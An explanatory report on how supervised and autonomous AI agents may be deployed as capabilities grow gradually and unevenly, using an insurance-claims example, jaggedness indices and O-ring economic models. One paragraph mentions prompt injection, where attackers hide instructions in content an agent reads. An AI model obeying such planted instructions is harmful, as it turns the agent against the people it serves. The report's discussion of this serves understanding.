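# Autonomous Multi-Agent AI under Gradual and Uneven Progress: The Form and Timing of Deployment

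## Basic ideas of supervision, autonomy and gradual takeoff

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment system, to take actions towards a goal over several steps. Organisations that use agents choose whether to supervise them and whether to use one or several. Deployment is supervised when a person approves, checks or can promptly interrupt an agent's work before its effects are final, and autonomous when agents' work takes effect without a person checking it first. AI systems are improving gradually, and much faster in some kinds of work than in others. This affects both choices and how soon groups of agents will work unsupervised.

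Suppose a customer claims on a household insurance policy for water damage from a burst pipe. Someone has to read the claim form and photographs, check that the policy covers burst pipes, estimate the repair cost, look for signs of fraud, settle on an amount and pay it. With one supervised agent, the agent works through the file and drafts a decision, which a claims handler reads before anything is paid. With many supervised agents, one reads the policy, another prices the repair, another compares the claim with earlier ones, and another combines the findings, but the handler still approves the payment. One autonomous agent reads the whole file, settles on £2,300 and pays it, and the insurer's staff see the case only if the customer complains or an auditor happens to select it. Many autonomous agents divide the work and pay the claim as soon as their combined result passes their own checks.

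The insurer can choose the level of supervision and the number of agents independently. It can add a fraud-checking agent and keep the handler, or remove the handler without adding a second agent. Supervision determines whether a person can catch a wrong payment before it goes out. The number of agents affects where the mistake can start, since errors in a group can arise in the handover between two agents as well as within one. The insurer can also mix levels of supervision, letting agents pay claims under £500 without approval while a handler approves the rest.

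### Agents and groups of agents

Researchers and companies do not agree on what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, gives two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. OpenAI's definition includes independence, so a supervised agent is almost a contradiction in terms. It seems better to keep supervision out of the definition, because otherwise the wording alone would rule out half of the insurer's options. Users are affected by the confusion too. The survey cites a study in which some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

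A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that divide work, exchange messages or act in a shared environment. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines or checks their results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the hypothetical example of a financial analysis. Agent A, the orchestrator, has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code on the figures to find trends, and Agent A writes the summary. Together they produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents might also find and borrow one another's skills without an orchestrator. The agents could divide the work in the same way whether an analyst approved every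 handover or saw only the final summary.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the range from supervised to autonomous work into five levels. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role that remains for the user. Its running example uses the same request, tools, shared machine and model that can operate a computer at every level. The user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

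| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | The user drives throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and both work on their own parts in parallel | The user can edit the agent's output or take over its work at any time |
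| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the planning and the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a login screen, an obstacle it cannot clear or an action that needs approval | The user approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finds the data, writes the code and delivers a finished report | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

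Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse. Before compiling the report, a level 3 agent may ask the user to describe what it should look like, while a level 4 agent has already picked a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks only for approval. Feng and colleagues worry that a user who sees little except requests for approval may start to grant them without reading. They also doubt that an agent can always tell which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about.

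In the insurance claim example, levels 1 to 3 are supervised deployment and level 5 is autonomous. Level 4 is a mixture, because a handler supervises only the payments that need approval and the agent settles the rest on its own. An off-switch changes little at level 5 unless somebody is watching the log and can press the switch before the money is sent.

Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, which is what the agent can do. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a weak one can run unattended if its task is narrow and simple. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

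The definitions separate autonomy from capability more clearly than the test that Feng and colleagues propose does. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of involvement it needs determines its autonomy level. But a more capable model would need less help, so the test measures capability as well as design. Capability can reasonably be seen as limiting how much autonomy is sensible, with the developer then choosing a level at or below that limit or, unwisely, above it.

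Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI, so in a group of agents an orchestrator is the user of the agents under it. An agent that prices repairs and asks its orchestrator to approve every estimate would therefore rank low on their scale, even though no person sees the estimates. Under the definition of supervised deployment given above, that work is autonomous, because no person approves it. Feng and colleagues expect a group of only level 1 agents to stall, with each waiting for an operator. They expect a group of only level 5 agents to exchange few messages, which would make it hard to steer or debug. They favour a mixture of levels, or many level 2 agents working together, though they report no experiment testing this.

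### Gradual and sudden takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the growth of AI from roughly human-level to far greater capability. A gradual takeoff is continuous, and people can observe it as it happens. In a sudden takeoff, most of the growth comes in a jump, or too fast for outsiders to respond.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the dispute over takeoff speed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They point out that the two best-known definitions measure different things. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff slow if it takes decades to centuries, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul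 Christiano measured economic output in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must be complete because an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over any longer stretch of growth containing that year.

Even a slow takeoff would be very fast on this definition. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year; at 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. "Gradual" therefore describes the shape of the curve and implies little about its pace. A three-year climb from human-level AI to superintelligence would be moderate on Bostrom's timescale, but could still count as slow on Christiano's definition if the economy had doubled over four years beforehand. "Gradual" also doesn't specify when takeoff begins. Sarma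 and colleagues note that even *AI 2027*, a scenario with very early dates for human-level AI, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff afterwards.

Christiano's post is the usual reference for the gradualist position, but he did not invent that position. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the post as building on older arguments by Robin Hanson and adding new ones. It also reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

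Gradualists argue that AI systems will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before they speed it up dramatically, and that people will put the systems to use at each stage. Yudkowsky replies that a system with nearly all of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzee brains are similar to human ones, but chimpanzees have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work directly on making systems useful, so usefulness should increase more smoothly. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems must cross some threshold before they become very useful.

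Sarma and colleagues describe the case for a rapid takeoff as a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do much of AI research improve their successors, shrinking years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory and before the outside economy has changed much. Others expect persistent bottlenecks. They think a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence, because the returns to research diminish or because hardware and data limit progress.

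If capability grows continuously, as the gradualist view holds, we can infer that there will be a period when agents are useful enough to deploy under supervision but still too unreliable to act autonomously. The insurer's problem arises in that period, which a sudden takeoff could make very short.

### Growth in capability and spread through the economy

AI can become more capable without the economy adopting it at the same rate. Economists call this adoption process diffusion. Sarma and colleagues split the path into three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; then it enters widely used products and workflows; then it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an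 economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because their predictions concern different stages.

The gaps between the stages can be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades from first adopting electricity to showing productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a claims department around agents. Capability can therefore grow quickly while diffusion stays slow, in which case outsiders may see little of what laboratories have. Modest improvements can also spread quickly and change a great deal. A technology can even spread widely while people still supervise it. For example, every insurer in a country might use agents while handlers still approve payments.

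### Many services in place of one agent

The speed of takeoff does not determine whether advanced capability will come as one system or many. Much of the earlier literature on superintelligence described a single agent that pursues goals and improves itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that perform tasks for people, such as language translation. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services, so it can produce a system for a new task when one arises. AI research also consists of tasks that can be automated, so the technology could improve recursively without any agent rewriting itself. In a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, Drexler described agents as products that are useful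 for providing various services but not central to the picture. Tomašev and colleagues name his model as a precedent for their own idea of patchwork AGI, general capability that arises from a network of agents, none of which is general alone. His work supports the idea of many systems much more than the idea of autonomous ones, because his services follow concrete human goals and he treated effective human oversight of design work as a source of value rather than an impediment.

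### Time horizon

If progress is gradual, we should be able to track it. One measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025. Sarma and colleagues define it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human professionals, that an agent completes on its own with a 50% success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of the tasks that take a skilled person fifteen minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours. Its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon, a stricter measure that some forecasters prefer, is between fifteen minutes and an hour.

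The hour refers to the person's working time, and the agent may need only a few minutes or may run all night. At its 50% horizon, the agent fails half the tasks. That is tolerable when a person reads the result, but far too high a failure rate for an insurer that wants to send payments without review. METR built the measure on software work, so an agent with a horizon of several hours there may have a far shorter one when judging a damaged ceiling from a photograph.

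## How uneven AI capabilities are and whether they will stay uneven

How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how well an AI agent will do it. An agent that reads an insurance policy well may still misjudge a damaged ceiling. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The term comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of agents that do scientific work. Using a language model greatly improved the consultants' results on work within its abilities, but worsened them on a similarly hard task beyond its abilities. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave a starker example in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of 2024 correctly answered about half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to tell whether two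 lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

An insurer can plan for agents that settle claims alone if the gaps in AI capabilities are about to close, but if the gaps will last, it needs to know which parts of the work will still need people.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose measuring unevenness against people. People are better at some things than others too, so a model counts as jagged only where its pattern of strengths differs from the human one. For each task i, the method takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores are spread:

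z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

A result of +1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person, ahead of about 84% of people if their scores follow a normal distribution. The next step clips the extremes at a limit C, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot swamp everything else:

z′_i = max(−C, min(C, z_i))

A model 40 standard deviations above people at arithmetic therefore gets a 3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

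J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′_i − z̄′)² ]

J lies between 0 and C. It is 0 when the model is better than people by the same amount at every task, or worse by the same amount at every task, so a very weak model can be as smooth as a very strong one.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles.

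| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Mean z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores each lie about 1.5 from their mean, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did a little better at maths and much better at the puzzles, so its index is lower, at 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret the drop between models as Gemini becoming smoother, though they offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

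Two tasks cannot show a trend. With only two, J is half the gap between the scores, and a third test could raise or lower it. The tests also have maximum scores, which correspond to a z of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1 and would give an index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the top of the maths test, so most of the room for improvement was in the puzzles, and the index was likely to fall whatever happened to the model's other skills. The index also depends on the comparison group. The example compares the maths score with expert performance and the puzzle score with a general human average. If the maths scores were also compared with those of ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 at maths, and the two indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

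Clipping can make the index fall even when the gap between scores widens. Suppose a model scores 5 and 1 on two tasks and its successor scores 9 and 2. The gap grows from 4 to 7, but clipping at 3 reduces both models' top scores to 3, so the index falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

A broad and varied set of tasks would reduce these problems. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the index for such a set, and Morris and colleagues leave it to future research. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, describes a way to collect the data. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. However, the profiles in the paper are hypothetical.

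*A Definition of AGI* (2025) comes closest to a broad measurement. It scores models on ten areas of human cognitive ability, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. These scores are averages, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an outstanding result in one area can hide a near-total lack of ability in another, such as storing long-term memories. The rise from 27% to 58% therefore doesn't show whether capabilities became more or less even.

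### Why AI is better at some kinds of work

Toner gives four reasons to expect unevenness to continue. One is that some results are easier to verify than others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It helps much less with business strategy, where a decision may take years to prove right or wrong, or with arranging a child's summer camps, which is not intellectually demanding but has no clear measure of success. In the insurance example, software can check the sums in a repair estimate, but an unfair settlement may go unnoticed unless the customer appeals.

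More tasks are becoming checkable, though. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, describes AI companies using language models on a massive scale to grade outputs that previously needed human judgement. One employee of a leading company had used AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments. Such methods could let companies train models on settlements and summer camps, provided that the grading model can reliably tell good results from bad ones.

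Toner also asks whether a job's context can be given to a model as text. This is easier in programming, because a codebase is already text. She contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the centre's finances within Georgetown University. The colleague uses several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date, and has to know whom to call when something needs an exception. An AI system built to do this work at Georgetown would probably need rebuilding for another university. By the same reasoning, an agent should do better with the wording of an insurance policy than with a claims handler's unwritten knowledge of which local builders inflate their quotes.

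Other people may also be trying to make the system fail. Companies whose agents read material from the open web face such opponents, as do armies and insurers dealing with fraud, while a scientist using AI on her own data does not. Toner says that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, already holds back the broad deployment of agents. This source of unevenness may be the hardest of the four to remove, since attackers can improve along with the models.

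The remaining cause of unevenness is physical work, which many jobs mix with work that can be done remotely. An event planner can do most of her work online but will do it better after walking around the venue. In some materials research, machines can already mix a compound and measure its properties, so an AI system can run experiments. But the research of Toner's husband, a chemist, is mostly building a part, finding out why it does not quite work and building another. A senior scientist could advise him over a video call, so the advice would count as a "cognitive" task by the usual test of whether it can be done remotely, even though it draws on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment.

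Programming suits AI in all four respects. A computer can test a program, the program consists of text, the people writing it usually want it to work, and the task requires no physical labor. A time horizon measured on software is therefore probably close to the best case for AI.

Toner's four causes do not explain every gap. Models in 2024 struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture cross once or twice, even though the answer is easy to verify, the picture contains all the information needed, nobody is trying to mislead the model, and the task involves no physical work. Some weaknesses must have other causes, perhaps how models process images or what their training happened to include.

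### The argument that the gaps will fill in

Many people expect jaggedness to be temporary, and Toner describes two common versions of this view. In one, AI companies will soon build "drop-in remote workers" that can do everything a human remote worker does, so employers won't need to adapt their workplaces to AI's weak spots. In the other, AI will automate AI research, and the automated researchers will fix whatever AI is still bad at. Toner's purest example of anti-jagged thinking is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and continues in a straight line to an automated AI researcher. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, but they too acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

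Toner accepts that these people may be right. She also thinks that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, and could be very disruptive before then. She disagrees with them about the period before that point, and wants forecasters to consider the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them, instead of extending a trend to its end point and assuming that nothing important happens on the way. For instance, a true drop-in worker might arrive only after less complete systems have transformed the workplaces it was meant to join.

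She develops her reply on automated research further in a later conversation, The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*. Some people, she says, assume that a system that is excellent at AI research could train a model to do anything, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others expect it to keep struggling with tasks such as designing biological molecules or judging how governments will react to a move, because it would have to find out how the world responds. She leans towards the second view. She also calls jaggedness "fractal", meaning that AI research is itself a collection of tasks, some of which AI will speed up much sooner than others.

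How quickly automated AI research could improve a model's weak areas depends on what the model lacks there. Automated researchers could quickly supply a better training method or more practice on problems that a computer can generate, but information about the world arrives only as fast as the world produces it. An insurer that wants to know which small water claims turn into lawsuits has to wait for the lawsuits, however good its researchers are. Both situations surely occur, which suggests that automated AI research would close some gaps abruptly and barely affect others. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the CSET workshop who had strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to highly automated AI research or a much earlier plateau. They warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how the research works.

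A different objection is that jaggedness may last but stop mattering. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* attributes this view to the writer Tomas Pueyo. On this view, human ability stays roughly constant while AI ability grows, so AI could become better than any person at running a vending machine even if that remains one of its weaker skills. Ethan Mollick, who wrote the piece and is one of the researchers who coined "jagged frontier", answers that AI and human abilities may never fully overlap. His main example is memory, because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do. He thinks this may prove harder to fix than researchers expect.

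Pueyo is right about the logic. A high jaggedness index does not guarantee that people will keep a role. A model with z-scores of 1 and 3, for example, has an index of 1 but beats the average person at both tasks. An insurer deciding whether to remove its claims handler should care more about the agent's lowest score on the tasks involved than about the index, since one weak step can hold up a whole workflow. Whether memory or anything else will keep that lowest score below human level is an empirical question.

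### Evidence that weak spots close

AI systems have overcome some weaknesses very quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the visual puzzles in the Gemini example, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. A forecast in spring 2025 that humans would keep their advantage in abstract visual reasoning would have been wrong within fourteen months.

Mollick attributes such jumps to AI companies concentrating on whatever is holding their systems back. When they solve that problem, other abilities that were already good enough suddenly become useful. He calls this kind of bottleneck a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single problem. In Mollick's example, models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once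 Google's image generator could draw coherent words, Google's software could draw each slide as a picture.

Statistical evidence also suggests that progress is fairly general. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank AI models. The median correlation between two tests is 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. It is 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model that ranks highly in one field tends to rank highly in others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single underlying dimension accounts for most of the variation across 39 tests. These results favour the view that whatever improves models in general will also improve their weak areas.

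Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found signs that the common dimension is weakening. Krakauer used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that explains the most variation among models. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, this combination explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. For models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to build specialised reasoning models, it explained 64%. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Even 64% is above the 40–60% that psychologists usually find in people's test scores.

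These correlations compare models with one another, but jaggedness compares models with people. Suppose that every new model gets better at both science questions and counting line crossings, but remains far above people at the first and far below them at the second. Scores on the two tests would correlate perfectly, and the models would still be just as jagged. Krakauer also points out that successive models improve at nearly everything, which inflates the correlations.

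*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks it covers, but the gains were uneven. They were largest in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity challenges. On those two benchmarks and a test of command-line work, the gains were clearly concentrated among the harder tasks, which was not the case on a health benchmark or a broad academic exam.

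The jump in ARC-AGI-2 scores is weaker evidence against Toner than its size suggests. The puzzles have answers that a computer can check, contain all the context a solver needs, and involve no adversary or physical work. On her account, AI companies should have been able to close that gap once they tried. The test of her view is whether progress is slower where her four causes apply.

### Weaknesses that remain

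Physical work fits her view best. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of where people still have the advantage, cites a finding from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But driving is also physical work, and the same report describes autonomous vehicles as a notable exception, with mass-scale deployment and promising early safety records. AI will evidently not catch up with people on all physical tasks at once.

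The results for office work on computers are less clear-cut. In the same Stanford report, AI agents failed roughly one attempt in three. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI tested models on 150 customer-support tasks in the company's simulation of a computer-parts retailer (*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 2026). GPT-5.2, the best model in December 2025, failed about 40% of them. Weak models made elementary mistakes, such as entering "gold", a loyalty tier, where the software required a customer's ID number. Strong models mostly used the software correctly but missed what a person would infer.

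In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets filed under "other" that staff should reclassify as returns. One customer wrote that her son had bought something with her card without permission, that she hadn't realised until the package arrived, and that she needed a refund. GPT-5 retrieved the message but left it under "other", although the package had arrived and would have to be sent back. All the context was in writing and a grader could check the answer, so this failure resembles the line-crossing puzzles more than the Georgetown finance office. This weakness may therefore disappear quickly.

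*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a comparison in the 2025 AI Index of AI agents and human experts on research tasks, based on a benchmark called RE-Bench. Given two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but given 32 hours, the experts outscored the agents two to one. People did better at sustained work, where early results change what is worth trying next. The agents tested are now at least two generations old, so the point at which people pull ahead has probably moved.

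That caution applies to nearly all evidence of what agents cannot do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that almost every result in its field describes a model that a newer one has replaced, and it recommends repeating such tests on each new model. The figures from Surge AI and Stanford also predate the models of summer 2026. They show that the gaps were real but are poor predictors of how long the gaps will last.

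There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers can record a gap closing only where they have a test for it, and the abilities that are hard to test may also be hard to train. Burnell and colleagues find good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in those for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which includes a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. An insurer would particularly want metacognition tested, because an agent that can tell when a claim is beyond its ability can pass it to a person.

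## How weak steps and compounding errors keep people in the work

Suppose that settling a water-damage claim takes ten steps, that a mistake at any one of them spoils the result, and that mistakes at different steps are independent. The agent's chance of settling the claim correctly is then the product of its success rates at the ten steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

If the agent succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps but only 60% of the time at judging photographs of the damage, it settles 0.99⁹ × 0.60, or 55%, of claims correctly. Judging photographs is the weak step, the least reliable part of the workflow and the one that limits the total. Raising the other nine steps to 99.9%, a tenfold cut in their errors, increases the total to only 59%. If instead a claims handler who is right 98% of the time judges the photographs, the total rises to 90% with no improvement in the agent. These numbers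 are invented, but the same thing happens whenever one factor in a product is much lower than the rest. An average hides the problem, since the agent's mean success rate across the ten steps is 95% even though it gets nearly half of the claims wrong.

The handler should take over only the weak step. If she did all ten steps herself with 98% accuracy on each, she would settle 82% of claims correctly, fewer than she and the agent settle correctly together.

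Small error rates also compound when no single step is weak. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has about an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes.

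### How a person's role can end suddenly

Suppose the agent gradually gets better at judging photographs while its other nine steps stay at 99%. As long as the handler judges the photographs, the total stays at 89.5%.

| Agent's success with photographs | Claims settled correctly by the agent alone | What the handler adds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.8% | 34.7 points |
| 80% | 73.1% | 16.4 points |
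| 90% | 82.2% | 7.3 points |
| 95% | 86.8% | 2.7 points |
| 99% | 90.4% | −0.9 points |

Her contribution shrinks steadily, but the insurer must either keep her in the process or remove her. Every claim goes to her as long as her contribution is worth more than her time, and after that none needs to. A single new model that moved the agent from 90% to 99% would take her from preventing one wrong settlement in every fourteen claims to causing a few. Other insurers using the same model would reach that point at about the same time, while an industry with a different weak step might be unaffected. Smooth growth in capability can therefore abruptly change one domain's need for people.

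The change is abrupt partly because the example gives the handler every photograph. If the agent could identify exactly which photographs it misjudges, it would pass her only that 40%. Success at that step would then be 60% plus 98% of the remaining 40%, or 99.2%, which is better than either achieves alone. As the agent improved, her share of the photographs would fall from 40% to 20% to 1%, and her role would gradually disappear.

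Whether agents can do this depends on the kind of work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They gave the agents 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks, and asked them to rate their confidence after each one. Average confidence matched the average success rate much better in recent models than in older ones. But the ability to separate successes from failures improved only on the customer-service tasks, with no noticeable improvement on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The insurer needs this second ability. An agent that reports 60% confidence in every photograph, and is right about 60% of them, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the handler decide which ones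 to check.

### The O-ring model

Economists call this "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so good work on one task is worth more when the others go well. In the insurance example, raising the success rate of the photograph step from 60% to 98% adds 35 percentage points to the overall success rate if the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, but only 5 points if they each succeed 80% of the time.

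Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others, and a firm may do best to automate several at once or none, even when the machines improve smoothly. Partial automation can also raise workers' income, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of jobs' exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many people AI will displace when tasks depend on one another. Workers have this protection only while a bottleneck task remains for them to do. A handler's pay could rise for years as the agent takes over everything except judging the photographs,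 and then fall when the agent learns to do that too.

*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives another reason to expect little change at first and more later: doing one task can make a person better at related ones. A handler who stops reading policies may become worse at deciding unusual cases, so the insurer might leave some of the reading with her even though the agent could do it. Automating the first few of these related tasks then has little or no effect on output, while automating the rest has a larger effect.

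In these models people are most secure at the steps AI does badly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that this need not be so if the agent can try again. In their model, AI carries out a chain of consecutive steps and a person checks only the final output. If the check fails, the AI repeats the chain until it succeeds. When one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is:

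t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, in arbitrary units of time:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two. Checking AI attempts at the second step until one succeeded would take 3.5 ÷ 0.30, or 11.7, compared with 6 for doing it by hand. With a person doing the first two steps, the total is 35.4. If the AI does all three steps instead, it succeeds on about one attempt in four, and a person spends 4 ÷ 0.2565, or 15.6, checking the results. This is the lowest total of any arrangement, even though the AI fails at the second step 70% of the time.

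The person still checks the work at the end of the chain, and the saving depends on how good that check is. In the model, the check catches every failure and takes the same time however long the chain is. That may be true when the output is a program that either runs or doesn't. But a handler who reads a finished settlement may have to look at the photographs again to know whether the agent misjudged them, and then the chain saves her much less.

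The same model also produces sudden changes. Demirer and colleagues take just the second and third steps and let AI quality, α, rise smoothly from 0 to 1, with success rates of α¹¹ at the hard step and α at the easy one. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92 the AI does only the easy step, and above that it does both. Human time stays at about 10.3 at the second switch, but the work changes abruptly. Just before the switch, a person spends 6 doing the hard step by hand and the rest checking the easy one, and just after it, all of the person's time goes to checking. Human time then falls quickly, to 7.4 at α = 0.95 and 4.5 at α = 0.99.

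Demirer and colleagues find signs of chaining in data on American occupations and on business processes documented by practitioners. The steps AI carries out are next to each other more often than would be expected by chance, and AI is more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. Comparing similar steps makes the result more convincing, although some workflows may suit AI throughout. A language model generated the order of tasks within occupations, but the results also hold for the processes that practitioners ordered.

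*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason the human role might never end. In its model, the cost of improving AI performance rises ever more steeply, so going from partial to full automation is disproportionately expensive for many tasks. A firm then does best to use AI for what it can do cheaply and pay people for the rest. This argument fits an insurer that has to pay for the improvement itself, but it is less reassuring for the handler if an AI company can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

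### Redesigning work around the weak step

Firms do not have to wait for AI to improve at its weak steps. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, uses an O-ring model in which a firm can pay to split a job into tasks and give each one to whichever of the person and the AI does it better. With success rates h for the person and a for the AI, output is the product of the higher rate at each task:

max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

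If splitting tasks between people and AI is cheap, a firm can make large gains long before AI's worst performance reaches human level. Splitting may be expensive when tasks are hard to separate. A firm that must assign whole bundles of tasks to either a person or an AI will gain little if each bundle mixes tasks AI does very well with tasks it does badly. But firms have some choice over how they bundle tasks. Existing job descriptions suited employers before AI, and *On Jaggedness* predicts that firms will make jobs easier to divide and build new sequences of tasks in which AI is good at every step.

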